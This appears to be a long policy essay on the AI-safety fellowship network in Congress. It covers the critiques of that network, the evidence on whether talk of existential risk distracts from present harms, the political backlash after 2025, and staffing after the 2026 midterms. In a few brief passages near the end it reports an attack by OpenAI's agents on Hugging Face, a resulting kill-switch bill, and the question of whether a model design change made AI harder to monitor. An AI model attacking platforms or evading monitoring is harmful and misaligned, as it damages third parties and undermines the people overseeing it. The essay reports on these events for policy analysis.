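**A revived technology assessment office** would cost about $100 million a year by Zach Graves's estimate, but all of the money would be public. Such an office can work quickly. The German parliament, which kept its equivalent, had a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT came out, according to Transformer. The old American office sent full reports to the committees that had requested them and summaries to other members. Such reports would not replace an adviser who can answer a question an hour before a vote.

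**More staff at the Government Accountability Office** would be easier to arrange, because its technology unit already exists and only needs more money from Congress. Its analysts could check what fellows and lobbyists tell a congressional office, though they would still work for the whole of Congress rather than for one member. Kevin Kosar points out that Congress can make its support agencies as large as it likes. But voters often think Congress already has too many staff, so few politicians want to argue for more.

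**Higher pay** would help with the most senior specialists. Britain exempted its AI institute from the usual civil service pay limits for this reason. Congress could not match the shares that AI companies offer, but it may not need to, since Horizon has far more applicants than places even though it deliberately limits pay. For junior and mid-level people, a shortage of posts is probably a bigger obstacle than pay.

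**Direct hiring** creates the posts, and both sides say they want it. Zwetsloot told Politico he hoped fellowships would one day be "no longer necessary", and Stretton asked Congress for money to hire experienced staff. At Horizon's mid-level salary of $130,000, one AI specialist for each of the 535 voting members would cost about $70 million a year before benefits. That is less than Graves's estimate for a new assessment office, though the 535 specialists would duplicate much of one another's work.

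Nathaniel Moran's AI post is a small trial of direct hiring. The new fellow will join his personal staff for the Congress that begins in January 2027, and Moran told Irwin that the fellow would work alongside the legislative staffer who already covers AI. Moran also sits on the House Ethics Committee, which writes the guidance on fellows with outside pay.

The post is more useful to Moran now because Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, taking the House by at least 259 seats to 173 according to Lau and colleagues, and will choose most of the committee experts. A specialist on Moran's own staff does not depend on which party has the majority, but could lose the job if Moran loses his seat or stops being interested in AI.

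Direct hiring removes the outside salary but not the other interests. Moran could hire a former Horizon or TechCongress fellow, who would bring the same training, friends and opinions to the job.

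## Whether the network narrows what AI policy is about

In 2023, Berkeley AI researcher Deborah Raji and Brown University computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian objected mainly to what the fellows believe, which a rule on who pays them would not change. Raji told Politico, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, that the network's interest in speculative dangers was "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". She feared it would steer lawmakers away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. According to Venkatasubramanian, the network's message to lawmakers was "You should be scared out of your mind, and only I can help you."

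The charge that the network narrows AI policy combines three claims: that people in the network think alike, that lawmakers have too little attention for both catastrophic risk and present harms, and that the network's remedies favour large companies. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a like-minded group would do little damage to other causes if Congress could deal with several AI problems at once.

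### How alike the network's members think

Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, and her co-authors studied the wider community from which the fellowships recruit. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (First Monday, 2024), they argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that improving the distant future is a moral priority) have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

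Ahmed and her co-authors argue that four of the network's activities reinforce one another: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. In their hypothetical example, a computer science student joins a reading group, follows the forums, chooses a career in AI risk and joins a company that builds language models. In her spare time she reads research posted on the same forums. She could spend years hearing mostly from people who share her worry about AI risk.

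The community also has a lot of money. *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse*, a Washington Post story that ran in the Anchorage Daily News in July 2023, reported that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on a pipeline of talent to fight rogue AI. That total covers think tanks, scholarships, prizes and YouTube channels, so government fellowships account for only a small part of it.

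In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed said she and her colleagues had seen people on the forums advise one another not to mention a project's link to effective altruism. This is troubling because a congressional office can't make allowance for a fellow's outlook if it doesn't know about it.

However, the study is better evidence about the community's most active members than about fellows. People who post on the forums and enter the prize competitions are likely to be unusually committed, and none of the four activities takes place in a congressional office. Ahmed and her co-authors also chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, including AI ethics researchers, so they can't show that people who fear catastrophe are more insular than their critics. Ahmed has also met people in the community who told her they didn't agree with all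 the ideas but liked the people.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reaches a similar conclusion about researchers. It describes a small, homogeneous community whose members share funders, employers, friends and sometimes homes. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual academic venues. One answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so the publication had a reason to criticize the network less harshly, which makes its criticism more credible.

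These researchers do argue with one another. Many of them work on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed it to Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Altman and Clark also disagreed openly about licensing. Raji and Venkatasubramanian were complaining about the shared view that catastrophe is the main problem, which people can hold even if they disagree about every remedy.

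People inside the think tanks disagree more on that point. Marek Posard, a sociologist at RAND, told VentureBeat that neither effective altruism nor its opposite, a movement for faster AI development, was "particularly helpful" to policy, and that "there are very real problems today". A CSET spokesperson told Politico that some of its researchers emphasised AI's present harms. Both institutions took tens of millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy and employed people who did not share its priorities.

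There is little evidence about the fellows' own views. Remco Zwetsloot of Horizon and an unnamed person close to the organisation both say the fellows hold varied views, but both have an interest in saying so. A few fellows have worked on subjects such as auditing AI tools for equity. Given where the programme first recruited, it is reasonable to think that Horizon's fellows worry about catastrophe more than the average congressional staffer does, but nobody knows by how much. An anonymous survey could settle the matter by asking Horizon fellows, AAAS fellows and permanent staff to rank the same list of AI problems.

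### Whether attention runs out

The second claim is that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the usual version of this argument into premises and questions each one. One premise is that such talk increases hype and investment in AI. The paper offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and people then became more worried because development was speeding up. Another premise is that talk of existential risk makes technology executives more prominent. The paper grants that executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could distract from present harms, but questions whether talk of existential risk made them prominent.

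Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the argument directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in all. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's present dangers, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in style. They then asked participants how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

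As intended, the headlines about existential risk raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment, they also raised the rating for present harms by 0.18 points, whereas distraction would have lowered it. The rise in the third experiment was smaller and could have been chance. Every group in the third experiment rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and rated present harms as more likely.

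One result in the second experiment went the other way. People who had read about existential risk thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so a few tests would probably look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect) was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The larger third experiment found no such drop. The evidence against distraction is therefore good but not perfectly consistent.

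But the participants were members of the public and didn't have to set a legislative agenda. A person can rate two dangers as extremely serious without choosing between them, but a committee has limited time, and the hours it spends on a bioweapons hearing are unavailable for one on facial recognition. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

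Steady public concern may not keep the congressional agenda from narrowing either. Most of the senior congressional staff surveyed in 2016 misjudged what their constituents thought about gun sales and carbon dioxide. If staff misjudge voters' views on AI as badly, a fellow's priorities could influence the agenda more than the voters' priorities do.

Jacob Metcalf, who leads an AI research programme at the institute Data & Society, told Hendrix that nonprofits linked to effective altruism and longtermism spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships, and asked how much "oxygen" that took up. He gave no source for the figure. It is plausible, since known grants to Horizon averaged about $10 million a year from 2022 to 2024, but that money also paid for placements in agencies and think tanks.

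A Senate office that takes a fellow to work on AI risk gains staff time, so its regular staffer may have more time for privacy. Jeffrey Hiday of RAND made a similar assumption when he told Politico that analysts could study catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. But a fellow can't give the senator more time or the committee more hearings, so any displacement of other AI issues would happen there.

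It happened on a small scale at one of Chuck Schumer's private forums on AI. According to Hendrix, Schumer went round the room asking participants to estimate the probability that AI would cause doom, which left less time for other questions. However, the organisers had not shut out critics of this emphasis, since Raji herself attended one of the forums.

The forums also did not produce a plan centred on catastrophe. In May 2024 Schumer and his three partners published a roadmap for AI policy. Frazier (2024) wrote in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* that the roadmap made headlines for its focus on innovation, though it had a section on guarding against risks. All three of Schumer's partners had hosted Horizon fellows. If the fellows were trying to put catastrophe at the top of the agenda, they did not succeed in the roadmap, and people worried about bias had at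 least as much reason to blame the enthusiasm for innovation as to blame the fellows.

### Who gains from the remedies

Critics of the network expect its rules to protect large companies from competition. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, explains how this could happen using the economists' idea of "Baptists and bootleggers", named after the churches that wanted bans on selling alcohol and the smugglers who profited from them. In R Street's version, sincere campaigners persuade lawmakers to see a new technology mainly as a source of harm. Industry lobbyists then bend the resulting rules in their own favour, so a fellow could help OpenAI without wanting to.

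For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed specialists about what they feared. The paper defines regulatory capture as policy that results from industry influence and harms the public interest. The 17 interviews took place in January and February 2024, lasted 40 to 60 minutes each, and were mostly with Americans from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. The team did not approach anyone then working for a company that builds general-purpose AI.

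Most interviewees feared that companies would face weak rules or none. Only three talked about companies using AI policy to hold back competitors, and two of those three doubted it. One thought such barriers mattered little when training a single model can cost a billion dollars. A $10 million licence, for instance, would add only 1% to that cost, and a start-up that can't raise the billion is shut out either way. The other said that AI companies had not yet found a way to make money and so were not trying to keep rivals out, which is much less true now than in early 2024.

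*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) supports the doubters, even though it argues against a central AI regulator and its case would be stronger if technology companies sought regulation to keep competitors out. It concedes that they have rarely lobbied for such rules, although they have often turned existing rules to their advantage.

Open Philanthropy replied that rules on the most advanced models would burden the largest companies most, but this is true only if the rules exempt smaller models. Which models legislators exempt probably matters more than whether the idea for the rules came from someone worried about catastrophe.

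The interviews are a weak test of the network itself, because Wei and colleagues asked about companies and trade associations, not foundations. They also interviewed only seventeen people, some of whom they found through people they knew. They showed each interviewee a list of possible forms of influence, which may have prompted some of the answers. RAND, which is at the centre of the network, had at least a formal connection to the study, because its ethics committee approved it.

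Wei and colleagues' interviews suggest that corporate influence is another possible explanation for a narrow agenda. Companies' power to set the agenda came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, more than any other form of influence. One AI ethics researcher said that companies keep the discussion on text and image generation so that policing, military and surveillance uses escape notice. These uses are among the present harms that critics accuse the network of crowding out. Companies' lobbyists also far outnumber the fellows in any one fellowship.

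One interviewee said that technical expertise in a congressional office sometimes makes the office less likely to choose the most extreme kinds of regulation. If that is generally true, fellows placed in these offices may soften the rules on powerful models as often as they tighten them. It would also explain why companies were willing to help pay for AAAS's fellows.

### The criticism over China

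The left-wing magazine Jacobin accuses the network of a different harm. *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* argues that most critics have looked only at domestic policy and missed the worst effect, an escalation of economic hostility towards China. It claims there was every sign that CSET had carefully directed the chip controls of October 2022. As evidence, it notes that White House officials formerly at CSET had written about using export rules to slow China's progress in AI.

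Ahmed makes a broader version of the criticism. The show notes to the podcast episode *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* attribute much of the urgency in AI safety to American hostility to China, particularly the fear that an authoritarian rival will build powerful AI first. Ahmed told Hendrix that American policymakers tie technology so closely to national dominance that they see criticism of technology as a threat to the country, and that companies take advantage of this.

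CSET generally answers doubts about its independence by saying it has "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations. That addresses whether Open Philanthropy ordered the policy, but Jacobin's charge could be true even if it didn't. A stronger answer is that the trade war with China was already under way when CSET's staff reached the White House, and both parties welcomed the controls. If former CSET staff shaped the design of the controls, they bear some responsibility for the harm done to relations with China, but no one has shown enough to justify the phrase "carefully directed".

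The criticism also fits poorly with Raji's, because chip controls are a concrete policy with immediate effects on trade, and the people who got them adopted were not just speculating. If both criticisms are right, the network is narrow in its reasons but not in the policies it works on.

Fear of China may even have hurt the network's other aims. People interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that companies regularly tell policymakers to avoid regulating AI so that the United States can win an arms race with China. People who argue that America must stay ahead in chips make the companies' case more convincing, and then have to explain why American developers should accept rules that could slow them down.

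### What legislators took up in 2025 and 2026

Bills on present harms did not become rarer as the network grew, though we would expect them to if concern about catastrophe were crowding out everything else. According to Transformer, legislators in 48 states had introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026 by about June. In Congress, the GUARD Act would require chatbots to check their users' ages. Also in about June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a nearly 270-page draft on governing the most advanced models.

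Proposals addressing present harms have also had more success becoming law. In May 2025 Congress enacted the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images. More than a year later, the House proposal on the most advanced models was still a draft. California enacted laws on both kinds of risk within about two weeks in autumn 2025. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who mention suicide.

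The Senate also continued to consider present harms while the network was getting the most press. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024. One was about deepfakes in elections, and industry insiders testified at another.

These examples rule out the crudest version of the charge but not a milder one, because a total does not show how attention was divided. Suppose the number of bills in a set of legislatures rises from 400 to 900 on present harms and from 10 to 100 on advanced models. Bills on present harms have more than doubled, but their share has fallen from 98% to 90%, so critics and defenders could both cite these figures. Because most bills fail, a count of enacted laws by subject would be more useful than the number or share of bills.

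The laws that passed also differ from the ones the critics most wanted. Raji and Venkatasubramanian talked about bias, privacy and the power of large companies, but both parties can more easily support laws on intimate images and children's use of chatbots. A member of Congress can vote for the TAKE IT DOWN Act without taking a position on algorithmic discrimination.

But the network is not the most likely reason that policy efforts on bias and privacy have fared badly. Congress had argued about a general privacy law for years without passing one before Horizon placed its first fellow. When Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, the same opponents defeated both the people worried about bias and those worried about catastrophe.

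The bills that members sponsor are public, which allows a finer test. A researcher could count each office's bills on privacy, bias and competition before and after a Horizon fellow arrived, and compare the change with that in similar offices that had no fellow or one from another programme. If Raji and Venkatasubramanian are right, the number of those bills should fall in the Horizon offices relative to the others.

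## Political backlash and whether placements last

80,000 Hours and the other strategists expected people placed in policy jobs to become more influential as they gained experience and contacts. Donald Trump's return to the presidency in January 2025 tested that expectation, because his government opposed much of what the Biden White House had done on AI. If influence accumulates, some of it should have survived the change of government.

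Departures in 2025 are a rough test of whether placements last, because a departure counts against the strategy only if the person would otherwise have stayed. Senior White House staff leave whenever the presidency changes party, and fellowships end after a year or two regardless of who is president.

### Who stayed and who left

The people nearest the president had the least protection, because they lost their influence when he left office. Ben Buchanan, the Georgetown professor whom Jason Matheny brought into the White House, told the Washington Examiner that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". Buchanan also said that Trump, like Biden, had used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to hire AI experts. So the legal route Buchanan took is still open, but Trump's officials now decide whom to hire through it.

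Matheny, who had moved to RAND in 2022, kept his job as its president because the position does not require the White House's approval. But Trump revoked the executive order that RAND had helped with, which was one of the main things Matheny's staff had worked on.

Junior people seem to have lasted better. Horizon reported in July 2026, a year and a half into Trump's term, that over 90% of its alumni had moved into policy and government jobs, though some may have left since. The two Horizon fellows known to have worked on export controls also got offers to stay in government. One of them worked for a House committee, where a new president has no say over hiring.

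Some people presumably left for AI companies. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, reported that the White House and its allies think Anthropic employs too many Biden-era liberals. That complaint is about party loyalty and provides little evidence about fellowships. Nobody appears to have counted the former fellows who moved from government to AI companies after January 2025, though Horizon and TechCongress could probably do so from the records behind their retention figures.

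### Collin Burns and the AI safety institute

In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and moved its focus from safety towards innovation, according to Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year*. In April 2026 the Commerce Department, which houses the centre, chose Collin Burns to lead it. Burns, who had been a researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, held the post for four days.

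In The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), a Commerce official said the department had decided to "move in a different direction" and selected Chris Fall while Burns was still being onboarded. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a Washington Post report that the White House pulled Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time. Both accounts could be true, since the department may have turned to Fall because the White House objected to Burns.

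This is the clearest reported case of the administration removing someone over ties to the AI safety world, though officials have not confirmed that as the reason. The press reports attribute Burns's removal to his ties to a company, and nobody has shown that a fellowship or an effective altruist group placed him in the job. His case still counts against 80,000 Hours' view in 2023 that people could move fairly easily from leading AI companies into government, because three years later he apparently lost a government post within a week for having worked at one.

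Fall resigned after three months without a public explanation, and Arvind Raman, the director of the centre's parent institute, took over temporarily. Fall had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term and had spent years in government research, so the centre's instability can't all be due to a purge of people with the wrong connections.

The centre has survived, but with less independence. According to an Associated Press report of 8 November 2026, carried in Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget is still $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked by the White House to report informally to one of the President's offices there. The AP also reported that some people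 thought closer ties to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and money. There is little sign of either so far. The White House left the centre out of Gold Eagle, a programme it launched to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

In June 2026 the Trump administration nonetheless blocked Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos, for nearly three weeks on national security grounds. Trump's own appointees made that decision, so the government's interest in dangerous models does not seem to depend on the people Open Philanthropy's money helped bring to Washington.

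Trump's AI advisers have been leaving their posts too. David Sacks stepped down as AI adviser in March 2026 and joined the president's council of science advisers. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that his colleague Sriram Krishnan was about to leave, and that Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council was continuing their work, including the push to override state AI laws. Smith (2026), in *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, argues that the framework the administration sent Congress in March largely reflects Sacks's worldview.

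An adviser's ideas can evidently outlast the adviser when colleagues and the president share them. Buchanan and Matheny also had like-minded colleagues, but the next president disagreed with them. Influence gained through placements may therefore survive staff turnover better than a change of the party in power.

### The campaign against effective altruism

The administration's attacks in September 2026 followed several days of alarming news. On 9 September, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and the heads of rival companies agreed. Public attention to AI risk rose sharply (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*).

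On 14 September, Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the idea of AI taking over was "a hoax". The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Sacks argued that groups linked to effective altruism formed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pressing for regulation that could handicap the United States against other countries. Scribner (2026) collected these statements in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) reports that Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir and a Trump ally, compared AI safety to Marxism-Leninism.

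A memo attacking the movement then circulated inside the White House. Curi and Caputo, who obtained it, reported that it was written by a Trump political adviser who does not work at the White House, though the news agency AFP later called it a White House memo. The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "shrimp over families", a reference to some members' concern for animals. The adviser also named Amodei as one of the people who built the network, and drew attention to his sister Daniela's marriage to Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive.

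Sacks is right that donors linked to effective altruism paid for many of the organisations that warn about AI. Open Philanthropy published its grants and explained why it wanted more people in policy. But the source of the money does not show whether the warnings are true, and Sacks's phrase is not evidence of what any placed person did in government. The attackers also had other motives. Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's surrogates saw Amodei as an easy foil, with midterm elections only weeks away.

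The movement's defenders mostly replied by explaining what it does. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that it would be "false to say EA is AI safety" and that global health and development had received much more money for years (Khaleej Times, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). The philosopher Peter Singer, who at first took the Defense Department's post for satire, cited an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that donations to the charities it recommends will save more than 340,000 lives (*La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*). Anthropic's leaders kept their distance from the movement. Daniela Amodei had said in 2025 that she did not identify with the term effective altruism.

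These replies describe the movement fairly but do not address what it has done in Washington. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads the giving organisation Giving What We Can, came closer to doing so when he told AFP that the movement was now large enough to be "really influencing the world", a claim its opponents would accept.

The campaign does not seem to have reassured the public about AI. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. After the election, 80,000 Hours reported in a podcast episode that 67% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Four in five Americans, and almost 80% of Republicans, wanted the government to keep safety rules even if the rules slowed development. Coxon's resignation and the July attack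 by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face probably explain more of this worry than the administration's posts. The polls measure opinion about AI, and someone who fears AI may still dislike the idea of a foundation placing people in government.

### What the investigations documented

The Washington Examiner's investigation of Buchanan, published in April 2026, has strong evidence on his employment and money. Government records show who hired him and under which law, and who paid him. The newspaper also reported that in 2025 Dustin Moskovitz transferred his stake in Anthropic, then worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

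The Washington Examiner's suggestion that Buchanan's work served Anthropic is an inference that the dates don't support. The evidence that Anthropic supported the October 2022 chip controls is a letter it sent to the Trump administration more than two years later, and a company can welcome an existing policy without having played any part in its adoption. The newspaper itself cautioned that Buchanan's and Matheny's ties to CSET did not mean that its donors had dictated their opinions, because donors often choose people who already agree with them.

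In September the same newspaper reported that allies of Anthropic back organisations outside government that warn about AI (Crozier 2026, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*). "Allies" is a loose word here, since a donor who also invested in Anthropic may have reasons for funding such a group that are unrelated to the company's profits.

The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, went much further and claimed that effective altruists had run a "premeditated" effort to win public support for a slowdown. It documented many links to the movement, including those of two nonprofits that helped organise an open letter. In July, 1,300 employees of AI companies signed the letter, which asked the government to slow the automation of AI research. One of the nonprofits, Encode AI, had taken money from two funders linked to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who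 is prominent in the movement. A leader of the other had worked for an effective altruist philanthropy. The newspaper also listed researchers' accounts on the Effective Altruism Forum and some of their marriages and past relationships.

Its case for a plan rests mainly on timing. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he announced his resignation, and three accounts, including one belonging to Encode's general counsel, reposted the announcement within 15 minutes. Coxon must have spoken to the Journal beforehand, as people who resign in protest often do. That doesn't show that anyone else planned his resignation, let alone that he, Encode and Amodei were carrying out one plan. Messages between them could show such a plan, but the newspaper published none.

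The Stanford Review also noted that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a bill requiring an AI "kill switch" two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the attack. It added that Anthropic ranks second among his campaign contributors. If the company influenced Lieu, campaign money is a more obvious route than a fellowship, and the newspaper did not identify any placed fellow who had worked on the bill. Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who is hiring an AI specialist, co-sponsored the Kill Switch Act. Irwin notes that Trump had endorsed Moran.

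### Working inside or speaking in public

Some people who fear catastrophe from AI also think placements are a poor way to prevent it. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who helped found the AI company Conjecture, argue in the essay *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* that people in the field soften their views when they talk to those in power. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, argued in a series of posts in 2025 that funders' money would do more in public advocacy.

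Fellows have reasons to soften what they say. According to Irwin, most Republican politicians are reluctant to discuss the risks of an industry so close to Trump. If a fellow tells such an office that AI may kill everyone, the office may stop asking for their advice, whereas a recommendation that companies report dangerous incidents may get into a bill. Recommending a modest measure can mislead the member, even though it isn't lying. If the member concludes that experts think incident reporting is enough, stronger rules will be harder to ask for later.

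Events in 2026 support Green-Lowe's side to some extent. 80,000 Hours has for years encouraged people to take government jobs, yet it credits the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation with doing the most to build support in Congress for action. By the Stanford Review's count, 27 members of Congress reposted Coxon's announcement, which received 175 million views, and no fellowship has documented anything comparable.

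But donors can't create another event like the Hugging Face attack, and an advertising campaign might achieve far less than Coxon did. People listened to him because he had worked at Anthropic, so he is also an example of what an insider can do by leaving. Despite this attention, Congress had still not passed a law on the most advanced models two months after his announcement.

The case for working inside government depends on what happens once politicians want to act. 80,000 Hours guesses that another shock could make them 10 or 100 times more willing to act than now. It expects the typical legislator in that debate to know less about AI, the public to support a simple demand such as "ban superintelligence", and some politicians to want to punish AI companies. Somebody would then have to turn a slogan into a definition that a court could apply, possibly within days. 80,000 Hours therefore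 advises people to draft good laws before the shock comes.

Preparing for hearings takes similar knowledge. For example, 80,000 Hours wants Congress to ask OpenAI under oath what experiments support its claim that a design change to its models, known as looped transformers, did not make them much harder to monitor. A staffer who covers AI along with farming and veterans' affairs is unlikely to think of that question.

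Outsiders can also write questions and draft bills, as Ash Carter did for the Nunn-Lugar Act. The choice between placing experts and persuading the public therefore depends on whether Congress has a greater need for willingness to act or for people who know what to write. At the moment, it seems to need willingness more. 80,000 Hours itself thinks that strong rules lack the votes to overcome Trump's veto, and placing another expert in a Senate office is unlikely to change that. This favours spending more on persuading the public now, while keeping enough trained people ready to use any opportunity that follows.

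### How the programmes adapted

From January 2025 Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress, so any programme that wanted access needed Republican hosts. That November, the Washington Examiner counted more Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices than in Democratic ones. Horizon appears to have adapted to Republican control, but it might have ended up with the same split without trying, because the majority party had most of the committee posts and offices choose their own fellows.

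Horizon's work with conservative partners is better evidence of a deliberate effort. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation co-sponsors Horizon's network for senior policymakers. The foundation's own fellowship for conservatives is also suited to a hostile administration, because its participants already work for Republican members of Congress or Trump officials, so nobody has to approve an outsider.

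Recruiting beyond effective altruism would also help. In a 2024 survey cited by Forlini, 70% of effective altruists described themselves as left-leaning. A programme that recruited mainly from the movement would have few candidates a Republican office would trust, whatever the candidates' views on AI.

State governments are another place to work on AI policy under a hostile president, and 80,000 Hours wants California to act as a stopgap until Congress acts. There is little sign that the largest AI programmes place people there, since neither Horizon nor TechCongress lists state governments among its placements.

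### What the 2026 elections mean for staff

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 (St. George, *Washington faces new reality after Democratic wave victory*, Scripps News, 2026). The Associated Press called the Senate for them that night, and they passed the 218 seats needed for a House majority, according to NDTV Profit's *US Midterm Election Results 2026* (2026).

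When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will choose most of the committee staff, including most of the small number who know AI well. Elizabeth Warren, who has worked with Jim Banks on chip controls, is in line to chair the Senate Banking Committee. Ted Cruz, who accused fellows in 2024 of shaping policy for their funders, will have less power to investigate them. Former fellows on Republican committee staffs will compete for fewer posts.

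New fellows will mostly arrive too late for this round of hiring. Horizon's 2027 class will not look for hosts until April, and by then the new chairs will probably have filled many of their posts. Alumni who already have Democratic contacts and a year or two of experience in Congress are best able to take these posts. The strategists wanted experienced people ready for openings like these, and the number of alumni Democratic chairs hire will be a useful measure of whether the preparation worked.

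Republican offices will still matter, because a bill usually needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 House members. By 80,000 Hours' count, Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, so they would need four Republicans to pass an AI bill and 11 to override a Trump veto. A fellow who helps a sceptical Republican senator understand a bill could therefore be worth more than one who joins the office of a Democrat already in favour.

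Moran's new specialist will start work with Republicans in the minority. AI policy advocates told Irwin they expect Moran to introduce and co-sponsor more bills next year, and lobbyists say he is quietly moving other Republicans towards a stronger position. Moran rejects that description and says lawmakers decide for themselves. He was already looking at a proposal by House Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer that combines parts of the Kill Switch Act with his own bill on incident reporting.

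Democrats could also use government funding bills to give the AI testing centre more money, as 80,000 Hours suggests, but they can't choose who runs it. Trump's appointees will control hiring in federal agencies until January 2029, so a fellow who wants to work in one still needs their approval.
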